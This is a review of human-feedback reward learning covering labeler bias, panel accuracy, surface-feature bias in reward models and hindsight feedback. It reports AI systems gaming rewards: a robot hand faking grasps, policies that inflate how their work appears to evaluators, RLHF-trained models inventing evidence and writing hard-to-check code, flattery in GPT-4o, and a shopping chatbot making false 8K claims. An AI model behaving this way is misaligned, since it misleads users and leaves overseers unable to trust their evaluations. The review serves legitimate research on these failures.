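Some failures are so rare that labelers may never see one. Suppose an agent makes a serious error that lasts a single step in 1% of its 1,000-step episodes. A random 25-step clip from one of those episodes has a 2.5% chance of including the error. The number of such errors expected in 1,400 random clips, as many as 700 comparisons contain, is

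$$1{,}400 \times 0.01 \times \frac{25}{1{,}000} = 0.35$$

There is about a 70% chance that no clip shows the error. Labelers would have to see about 12,000 clips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Longer clips don't raise the expected number of errors if the total footage stays the same. The 1,400 clips contain 35,000 steps, equivalent to 35 full episodes, which would also contain 0.35 errors on average. Short clips are better for a brief, self-contained error, because the error would probably decide the comparison and the reward model would have to link that judgment to only 25 steps instead of 1,000. Longer clips are needed when a failure takes time to unfold. If a robot picks up a tool at step 100 and should have returned it by step 400, no 25-step clip can show the mistake.

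Selecting pairs of clips on which copies of the reward model disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, might help. Their method starts from ten times as many candidates, which in the example would contain 3.5 of the errors on average. But the copies may not disagree about a kind of error that is missing from their labeled training data. They might all give the clip a high score because it resembles good behavior.

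Selecting by disagreement doesn't reliably improve training in general, either. Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested it on 12 tasks with calculated labels. When combined with the paper's own learning method, selecting by disagreement matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks but did much worse on two. It might be safer to search directly for clips that show known dangers, such as collisions, and add them to the random ones.

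### Whole trajectories

People can also compare complete episodes, as in earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many judgments as Akrour's group, with less than ten times as much human time.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues for using whole trajectories. Regret and partial return can predict the same choices for whole trajectories, in which case a developer doesn't have to know which one people use. The paper's tasks also include failures that a short clip could easily hide. In one, self-driving cars learn to block a highway on-ramp so that highway traffic can keep moving quickly. A second or two of video might show only fast traffic and a few cars waiting to merge.

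Comparing whole episodes makes it harder to assign credit to individual steps, and the researchers suspect that this made their results noisier. They calculated the labels, so nobody had to watch the episodes. One of their tasks, controlling a diabetic patient's insulin, runs for 5,760 steps. A person comparing two episodes of that length would need a summary, and the label would then depend on what the summary included.

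*SP3O* provides some evidence for segments. On three simulated robots, it beat three methods that compare whole trajectories when episodes were longest, using at least one of the three clip lengths tested. But the algorithms differed in other ways, and judging the segment method by its best of three lengths favors it. *PAWS* uses short segments because people find it hard to give reliable preferences over long trajectories.

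How hard a long segment is to judge depends on what people have to decide. In *TraCeS* (2025), a person watched complete 150-step runs of a simulated robot and recorded only whether it fell. From 100 of these labels per training run, the method learned to attribute falls to particular steps, and the robot avoided falling more often than with two other methods. A fall is easy to notice in a clip of almost any length, but comparing two whole episodes is much harder because people have to weigh the good and bad moments of each.

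For agents that operate computers, raters may need to see the full record. To build *OSReward* (2026), a test of automated judges for such agents, three people independently labeled every trajectory after reading all its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Labeling and checking took about 800 hours. That may be reasonable for a test set, but it would be a lot of work for labels that have to be updated as the policy changes.

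A possible compromise is to show labelers a time-lapse of a long trajectory. *Robometer* (2026), a robot reward model trained on comparisons of trajectories, uses a similar input, a fixed number of frames spread evenly across a random stretch of video. A time-lapse would show slow progress well, but a one-step error could fall between two frames.

### Getting more from each viewing

Developers can also change what people do while watching. In *Grana* (2026), 12 people labeled 100 videos of robots handling objects. Giving numerical scores took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, marking where each subtask began and ended took 1.1, and marking both the subtasks and the stretches of good or bad action took 1.5. With the faster methods, 90% to 96% of labels followed the rules without correction, compared with 76% for numerical scores.

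These times are close to those for short clips. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair of 1.5-second clips, or 1 to 1.7 minutes per minute of video. Marking up a long video therefore needn't take longer per minute of video than comparing short clips, and the person sees each moment in context. The marks also indicate where the reward model should assign credit, which a single verdict on a long video doesn't.

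Matching the conditions in two clips can make them easier to compare without changing their length. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both clips have the same start, goal and obstacles, and people also give reasons for their choice. Matching the clips prevents an agent from being preferred because it started in a better position, which the delivery experiment suggests is a real problem. Developers can match clips this way only where they can reset the environment to a chosen state.

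The time between the two moments being compared may also matter. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used scores that 50 people had given continuously while watching agents learn three games. The same person often gave very different scores to similar behavior. Ji and Chen think people's standards shift as they come to expect more of the agent, although the scores could also vary for other reasons, such as lapses of attention. They therefore converted the scores into comparisons only between moments in the same five-second window. This keeps the standard nearly constant, but it never directly compares an early attempt with a later one.

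Asking several questions about each pair of clips reduces the viewing time per judgment. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people named the qualities they cared about and compared two robot trajectories on each. For a task involving toast, 295 pairs produced more than 1,477 judgments, about five per pair, under 41 different labels. Each judgment took about half as long as a single overall preference. Developers could use the time saved to show longer clips, but if a general impression of skill influences all five judgments about a pair, they may contain little more information than one.

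## How a reward model absorbs and amplifies shared errors

Most accuracy figures in thin-slice research describe a panel's average rating. A comparison used to train a reward model often comes from one labeler, but the model combines hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so its scores behave more like a panel's average than one person's opinion. Combining comparisons removes many individual mistakes but leaves the ones labelers share.

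### From a panel to a single judge

In their 1992 meta-analysis, Ambady and Rosenthal defined accuracy as the match between the criterion and the group's consensus judgment. The groups ranged from 2 to 446 judges, with a median of 37. Kenny (2021), a psychologist who studies first impressions, notes that correlations computed this way describe the group, not an individual judge.

A standard formula connects the two. If single judges correlate with the criterion at $r_1$ on average, and with one another at $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges correlates with the criterion at

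$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

If each judge's ratings are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, averaging leaves their covariance with the criterion at $r_1$. But the judges' private differences partly cancel, which shrinks the variance of the average to $(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the formula. Tsujimoto, Hamilton and Berger (1990), in *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity*, found that a simple equation predicts a panel's validity extremely accurately, and that averaging can help a lot when judges overlap little.

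The formula also works backward. With a panel correlation of .39, 37 judges and an agreement of .2 between judges,

$$r_1 = .39\sqrt{\frac{1+36\times .2}{37}} \approx .18$$

A judge with a correlation of .18 orders about 56% of random pairs correctly, compared with 63% for the panel.

The .2 is an assumption, but measured values are close to it. Kenny describes a 1924 study in which 70 observers rated sorority and fraternity members seated on a stage for traits such as leadership and sound judgment. Two observers' ratings correlated at .20 on average. Agreement about how likable people seemed was .14 among psychology students who had just met. In the 1993 teacher study it was .36, for judges combining many ratings of each teacher. The estimate for a single judge changes little across this range.

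| Agreement between judges | Single judge's correlation | Random pairs in correct order |
|---|---|---|
| .14 | .16 | 55% |
| .20 | .18 | 56% |
| .36 | .24 | 58% |

Some researchers have avoided the formula by scoring judges one at a time. Carney and colleagues did this and found an average correlation of .25 across all eight qualities and all clip lengths, which corresponds to ranking 58% of pairs correctly. They also cite a meta-analysis of intelligence judgments from faces and a study of rapport between two people talking, both of which found an average of .19 for individual judges. These studies used different criteria from the 1992 collection, so the match with .18 is partly luck, but they give no reason to think a single judge does much better.

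In *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, people in China rated strangers' personalities from their social-media posts. For four of the five traits, single ratings correlated between .13 and .17 with how the strangers expected others to see them. Averaging the same ratings raised the correlations to between .28 and .30.

The teacher study's correlation of .76, which came from nine judges, also shrinks for a single judge. The judges' agreement was .36, so the formula gives about .50. One undergraduate watching the silent clips would have ordered 67% of random pairs the same way as the students' evaluations did, compared with 77% for all nine together.

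### What judges have in common

Under this formula, the panel's correlation approaches a ceiling of $r_1/\sqrt{\rho}$ as the panel grows, which is .41 for the figures above. A panel of 10 judges would reach .35, a panel of 37 would reach .39, and a panel of 446 would still be just below .41. This may be why Ambady and Rosenthal found no significant relation between the number of judges and accuracy.

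Agreement between judges puts an upper limit on their accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, because they can agree for reasons unrelated to the criterion. If the criterion were the only thing their ratings had in common, two judges who each correlate with it at .18 would correlate with each other at .18 × .18, or about .03. The measured correlation between judges is about .20, so most of their agreement comes from something else. They may be responding to a real quality that the criterion misses, the criterion may be a noisy measure, or nearly everyone may be making the same mistake.

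In an example from Kenny, someone who wrongly believes he is athletic wears athletic clothes, and the people who see him conclude that he is athletic. Asking more people wouldn't correct the mistake. Kenny argues that strangers can agree about a person only if they share beliefs about what appearance and movement reveal, and those beliefs may be true, partly true or false.

In *Can Judgments of Threat Reflect an Approaching Person's Trait Aggression?*, average ratings of how threatening 22 people seemed correlated .43 with their aggressiveness. The averages from the paper's two studies correlated .98 with each other. At those correlations, the two sets of averages would rank about 94% of random pairs of people in the same order, but the ratings would match the order of aggressiveness for only 64% of pairs. Anyone who checked the first study against the second would have found almost perfect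 reliability. The .43 is imprecise because so few people were rated, and its confidence interval runs from about zero to .79. Even at .79, the ratings would agree with aggressiveness much less closely than the two studies agreed with each other.

Common measures of agreement can make the problem harder to notice. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) point out in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that Cronbach's alpha, which researchers often report as a measure of agreement, rises with the number of raters even when agreement between them stays the same. If any two raters' ratings correlate at .20, alpha is about .71 for ten raters, .90 for 37 and .96 for 100.

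The part of an impression that raters share is also more stable than the part peculiar to each rater. Kenny describes a 2015 study in which 145 students rated ten teachers from a six-minute video and again weeks later after a 40-minute live lecture. The part on which students agreed correlated .86 across the two occasions, while the part peculiar to each student correlated only .24. A longer look therefore doesn't necessarily correct a shared first impression, though the stability could equally mean that the first impression was right.

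### A reward model as a model of its labelers

Each comparison in a training set may have only one label, but the reward model has to give similar clips similar scores, so it in effect pools their labels. If a hundred labelers each judge a different clip of a robot stumbling, one labeler's mistake has little influence when the other 99 labels disagree with it.

A statistical model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted linear models to the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test scores to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. On average, the models' predictions correlated .31 with the actual diagnoses, and the psychologists' judgments correlated .28. Models of judges also did better than the judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's larger collection of tasks, because the models are perfectly consistent.

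The advantage may have little to do with the judges' particular weights. In a 1979 review, Robyn Dawes reported that linear models with random weights did about as well as models of the judges, or better, as long as each weight had the right sign. Using roughly sensible cues consistently was enough to match the models of the judges. By the same reasoning, if judges have the sign of a cue wrong, a model of them will apply that mistake consistently too.

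A small example shows both effects. Suppose clips vary independently in quality and smoothness, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each labeler's impression of a clip is its quality, plus half its smoothness, plus private noise with a standard deviation of 2. A labeler picks the better of two random clips 64% of the time. With enough labels, the private noise averages out and the reward model learns quality plus half of smoothness. It then picks the better clip 85% of the time, much more often than any one labeler, but it keeps their full bias toward smoothness.

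Averaging reduces individual quirks only if many people supply the labels. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for their backflipping robot themselves. When one person labels everything, that person's lasting quirks appear in all the data, and the reward model learns them as part of the goal. Averaging several copies of the reward model, as Christiano's group also did, doesn't remove these quirks, because every copy learns from the same people.

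### Training a policy against the model

The 85% success rate applies to random clips, but a trained policy doesn't produce random clips. Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the score most easily. In the example, suppose the same amount of change to the policy could add either 1 point of quality or 3 points of smoothness. The quality would raise the score by 1 and the smoothness by 1.5, so training would favor smoothness, and the robot would become smoother without getting better at its task.

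Training amplifies labelers' shared errors when the labelers rely on a cue that is easier to produce than the quality it usually indicates. If quality were easier to improve than the cue, training against the same flawed score would mostly improve quality.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object. Evaluators mistook this for a grasp because they were judging a flat image, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it.

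Before training, an attempt that looked like a grasp on camera probably was one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 early attempts look like a grasp and 95 of those are real. A person who trusts the image is then right 95% of the time. But holding a hand in front of the camera takes less precise control than closing it around an object, and the policy learns to do that instead. If 6,000 of a later 10,000 attempts look like a grasp and only 300 are real, a person who trusts the image is right 5% of the time, even though the evaluators are judging the same way as before.

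OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators estimate depth. Without the lines, evaluators would have made the same error even if there had been more of them or they had watched longer clips from the same angle.

### Feedback from a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally analyze training on feedback from people who see only part of what happens. They assume that evaluators form beliefs about the whole trajectory from the part they see, and are more likely to choose a trajectory the better they believe it to be. They prove that, under certain conditions, training will produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is (deceptive inflation), goes out of its way to make a good impression (overjustification), or does both.

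A short calculation shows why. Let $J$ be the true expected return of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the return that people would credit it with on average. Write $E^+$ for their average overestimate and $E^-$ for their average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Training on people's choices raises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose people rate the resulting policy at least as highly as the truly best policy, but its true return is lower. Then $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger for this policy than for the best one, so people overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

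Suppose one fixed camera films a cleaning robot. The best policy is worth 10, and people rate it 10. Another policy sweeps some of the dirt under a rug and finishes early. It is worth 7, but people can't see under the rug and rate it 11, so training favors it. This is called deceptive inflation, and it can happen without any intent on the robot's part.

To illustrate overjustification, suppose a robot's best policy does some of its cleaning out of view. This policy is worth 10, but people assume the worst about what they can't see and rate it 8. Another policy carries every object past the camera before putting it away, which wastes time, so it is worth only 9, and people rate it 9. People judge the second policy accurately, but because they underrate the first, their labels train the robot to spend effort on being seen to work.

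Lang and colleagues then ask whether a developer who knows exactly what people can and can't see could correct for what they miss. In some cases the developer can work out the true return from the feedback, apart from a constant. In other realistic cases, no amount of feedback is enough to determine it. For instance, if people always assume the same amount of dirt is under the rug, the developer can't learn from their choices how much they mind it.

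The account also applies to short clips, since a 1.5-second clip leaves out what came before and after it. Instructing labelers to judge only what they see, as Christiano's contractors were supposed to do, doesn't give them that context.

### Surface features in text reward models

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from reward models for chatbots, because researchers can rewrite an answer to change one feature and see how the score changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model produced two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature than the other. Both versions were rewrites, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority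 decided.

Across four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data, the amount of a feature correlated .36 with the models' choices and −.12 with people's, so the models rewarded features that people, on average, slightly disliked. The reward models and three commercial chatbots used as judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

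Some of that conflict comes from noise in the human verdicts. If each person agrees with general opinion 70% of the time, a majority of three does so about 78% of the time, and even a perfect model of general opinion would seem wrong on the other 22%. Such noise can't explain disagreement above 50%, or correlations with opposite signs.

Reward models amplify shared errors partly because scoring turns a mild preference into a consistent one. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(65.5/34.5), or 0.64. When two answers are otherwise equal, the structured one therefore always gets the higher score. The reward models favored the structured version in 89.5% of the test pairs. Training a policy on such scores encourages it to use lists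 in nearly every answer, even though people chose the unstructured answer in about a third of the original comparisons.

Jargon may be a clearer example of an error than lists, since the models' preference for lists conflicted with people's on only about 15% of pairs. In the training data, people chose the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, but the models favored jargon far more than the people in the test did.

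It is less clear that the original labelers were mistaken about jargon. They may have chosen expert answers for being correct, and expert answers contain technical terms. The reward model could then have learned to use the terms as a proxy for correctness, an error the labelers themselves didn't make. The study can't separate the two explanations, because the people who judged the rewritten answers hadn't labeled the training data and were looking at different questions.

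### Correcting one bias at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding training pairs in which the answer with more jargon, padding or flattery was marked as worse. This cut the average gap between how often models and people favored the altered answers from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of individual pairs on which models and people disagreed fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Performance on a general benchmark for reward models stayed about the same.

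Removing one bias can strengthen the effect of another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model while subtracting points for every extra word or part of a word. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. The language model also got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

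The mechanism follows from how this kind of training works. Developers usually limit how far the policy can move from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the best policy within that limit chooses an answer $y$ to a question $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets how strict the limit is. Suppose a chatbot has three ways of answering a hard question, equally likely at the start, and $\beta$ is 1. The reward model gives 2 points for length and 1 for confidence.

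| Kind of answer | Score | Share after training | Score without the length bias | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 2 | 67% | 0 | 21% |
| Short and hedged | 0 | 9% | 0 | 21% |
| Short and confident | 1 | 24% | 1 | 58% |

The correction completely removes the reward for length and leaves the bonus for confidence at 1 point. But the share of confident answers rises from 24% to 58%, because long answers no longer have the advantage that let them displace confident ones.

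A test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers would miss this, showing that the length bias was gone and nothing else had changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The fixed set doesn't show which answers the newly trained policy will produce. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or select answers, starting from at least two different policies, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results.

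They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to certify success, though the methods may still have worked. They showed a shift from length to confidence using only one small language model and one reward model, so how often such shifts happen is still unknown.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) can correct several biases together by editing a finished reward model instead of retraining it. The method finds the direction in the model's internal representation associated with a feature such as length, then reduces how much the final score depends on it. The hardest test used pairs of answers in which style conflicted with human preference. Before editing, five reward models chose the preferred answer 33% of the time on average (range 20% to 51%), where guessing would give 50%. Correcting one feature for each dataset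 raised the average by 15.7 percentage points, and correcting several raised it by 18.0.

That brings the average to about 51%, so the corrected models still did no better than chance on these pairs. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, and one model improved from 20% to 56%. Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots with an edited reward model and found less padding and flattery at similar quality. This is the kind of evidence Lamparth's group asks for, but another language model judged the quality, and it may share some of the biases being tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial chatbots favored flattering answers in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

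### How much fresh labels help

Developers can keep collecting labels while the policy trains, so that people see its latest behaviour. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presents this as a safety feature that lets a person "spot and correct any undesired behaviours." The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Christiano's group collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and a Pong agent learned to keep volleys going indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent pursued that part.

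However, the labels in that comparison came from the game's score rather than from people, so they contained no human errors. The experiment shows that fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors in situations missing from its earlier training data, but it doesn't test whether they correct mistakes that people would repeat on the new clips.

Fresh labels should help with a shared error to the extent that labelers can recognize it once it becomes common. If labelers catch 20% of the robot hand's fake grasps and choose at random when two clips seem equally good, they will prefer a fake grasp to an obvious miss 90% of the time and a real grasp to a fake one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a miss scores 0, a fake grasp scores ln(90/10), or about 2.2, and a real grasp scores about 2.6. An agent that can fake a grasp every time then gets a higher average score by faking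 unless its real attempts succeed at least 84% of the time. Doubling the number of labels would make the estimates of these scores more precise but would not change the scores themselves.

If a better view, such as OpenAI's depth lines, lets labelers catch 80% of the fakes, the same calculation gives a fake a score of 0.4, while a real grasp still scores 2.6. Attempting a real grasp then scores better on average than faking one once about 16% of attempts succeed.

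The timing of labels also matters. Christiano and colleagues collected fewer labels per step as training went on, with the rate falling by about half each time the number of steps doubled. On that schedule, steps 10 million to 20 million get roughly as many labels in total as steps 1 million to 2 million. This makes sense if the reward model mostly needs to learn the basics early on. But it leaves fewer labels per step late in training, when the policy has been optimized the longest and a trick that was once rare is most likely to have become common.

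## Quick ratings of chatbot answers

A labeler who rates a chatbot usually sees a whole answer, but still judges from a thin slice. People read quickly and often don't finish, and one answer is a small part of an exchange whose consequences may come days later. Labelers who read more carefully can catch mistakes in the answer, but they still can't tell how its advice will turn out.

### How people read before choosing

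He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 professional annotators as they compared pairs of chatbot replies. Across 4,200 judgments, the annotators took an average of 57 seconds to judge which reply was more helpful (median 47) and 56 seconds to judge harmfulness (median 48). These times exclude idle pauses of more than 30 seconds.

That is probably too fast to read every word. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pairs from the same public collection, and a prompt with its two answers averaged 356 words. If the items in the timing study were about as long, a labeler would have had to read about 370 words a minute, while adults usually read about 240.

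De Langis's group also recorded which words people read by blurring the text, so that each of 300 crowd workers had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. People rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end, especially in the answer they rejected. They seem to have often made up their minds partway through. People don't normally read by uncovering words with a mouse, so the exact pattern may differ on an ordinary screen.

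If labelers stop reading early, the opening of an answer works like a thin slice. An answer that begins well and goes wrong in its last paragraph could then get a good rating. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for collecting votes on chatbot answers, lists the disproportionate influence of an answer's opening as a known bias in such data. It adds that people may prefer a chatbot that responds faster, regardless of what it writes.

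Skimming didn't make labelers disagree more. Pairs of labelers who agreed had lingered on 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had lingered on 57%. Those who disagreed had read slightly more slowly, perhaps because hard choices take longer and also make people more likely to disagree. But agreement is a poor test of whether skimming does harm, because two people who stop reading before they reach a mistake will both miss it and agree.

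A better test would vary how much time people get and check their answers against the truth. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) comes fairly close. Participants with enough time scored better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance than those under time pressure. They did a critical-thinking task rather than choosing between chatbot answers, so the study supports only the general point that hurrying makes evaluation worse.

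The time raters need depends on the material. The instructions in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people evaluate AI-written legal work, allow up to 20 minutes per evaluation and state that some documents exceed 100 pages. Nobody can read 100 pages in 20 minutes, so even these raters must judge the longest documents from a sample of the text.

### Answers that look right

Quick checking becomes a bigger problem when a chatbot trains on the results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of the same language models before and after such training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it and could run their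 own tests.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Reading one at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on searching the passage and on the model's argument.

Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved but barely changed the share that were correct. The table's error rates cover all the answers people evaluated, while the last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

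| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes on general chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

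In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. This wasn't because they made less effort, since after training they still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

The trained models had become better at passing people's checks. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often, so the main problem was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

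The experiment never varied the time limits, so it can't show whether they caused the rise in evaluators' errors. Hurried labeling isn't necessary for the effect, because the largest rise came from training with the reward model in the table's second row, which was based on labels from people who had no time limit. The programming reward also came from two automated tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how their evaluators checked programs.

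The models had about seven billion parameters, small by today's standards, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. But the general problem has persisted. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that people's ratings of advice from a conventionally trained shopping chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases turned out. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that a reward model for counseling conversations was still easy to exploit.

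### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

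Users give an answer a thumbs-up before they have acted on it. Someone who asks whether to send their boss an angry message may be pleased to read that the message is brave and justified. Their rating reflects that pleasure because they don't yet know how the boss will react.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and both the automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It therefore measured much the same immediate approval that the new reward encouraged, and a model that had learned to please people would tend to pass.

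The testers had no measurement to set against those numbers, because OpenAI's release process included no test for flattery. Their unease may have been a gut feeling, but it wasn't a thin-slice judgment, because they were experienced staff who had spent a lot of time with the model.

It is unclear from this episode how much harm the thumbs ratings did on their own, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

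Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the reward based on thumbs ratings was too easy to optimize. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Hired labelers would have less reason than users to be pleased by praise for a user's business plan, but they would also know less about what the user needed.

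### Rating advice after the outcome

A labeler who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out. Labelers watching robot clips may also forecast what comes next, but a chatbot can tell its labelers what to expect. Liang and colleagues argue that training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising expectations.

In simplified form, they compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

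$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

$s$ stands for the facts, such as what a television can do, and $U(s)$ is how good the customer's decision is given those facts. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible facts. The first expression uses the probabilities $b$ that the customer believes after talking to the chatbot, while the second uses probabilities $P$ from a separate prediction that the chatbot's answer can't influence.

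Suppose a customer needs a screen with 8K resolution, and a television has a 10% chance of having it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot makes the customer 90% sure that the television has 8K, the customer buys it. The foresight value, which is what the customer expects to gain, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The hindsight value, which is what the customer gains on average, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest chatbot would persuade the customer not to buy, so both values would be 0. The false claim is therefore rated above honesty if the customer rates the chatbot immediately, but below it if the customer waits for the outcome.

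Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulate them. The chatbot talks to a simulated customer, the customer decides whether to buy, and a language model generates the outcome. The evaluator then compares the service with the service in another chatbot conversation. In the main experiments, one large language model played the customer and the evaluator and generated the outcomes.

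When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, given after simulated outcomes, satisfaction and real value rose together. Training on immediate feedback also lowered the real value of restaurant recommendations and course advice, while training on hindsight feedback raised it.

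The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants received a requirement, asked about products, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
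| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is strong evidence about the test but weaker evidence about human feedback in training, because the training feedback came from a language model. The task also suited the method, since the simulation can immediately reveal a simple fact such as whether a television has 8K resolution. A simulated outcome would be little more than a guess for a question like whether someone should leave a job, where the answer may take years to become clear.

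Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate, since the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the prediction. But a chatbot could still learn to exploit a consistent error. If the simulation overestimated how well new businesses do, training would reward advice to start one, even if the chatbot described the risks honestly.

### Ratings without a stable preference

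In both the shopping study and the GPT-4o episode, people liked an answer for the wrong reasons. Sometimes a labeler may have no real preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that chatbot training data contain many of them.

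Some people rated the same or similar material more than once on a scale of up to 100 points. Pairs of ratings from the same person differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time in the first dataset and 36% of the time in the second. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harmfulness.

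The researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to identical material. They counted 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. In one case of the second kind, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. These percentages describe only a small set of inconsistent ratings. The classification is also partly the researchers' judgment, since it depended heavily on whether the material seemed to give people anything to have an opinion about.

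Inconsistent raters also rated requests as less harmful. This is a more serious problem than random answers, which would mostly average out in a large dataset. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

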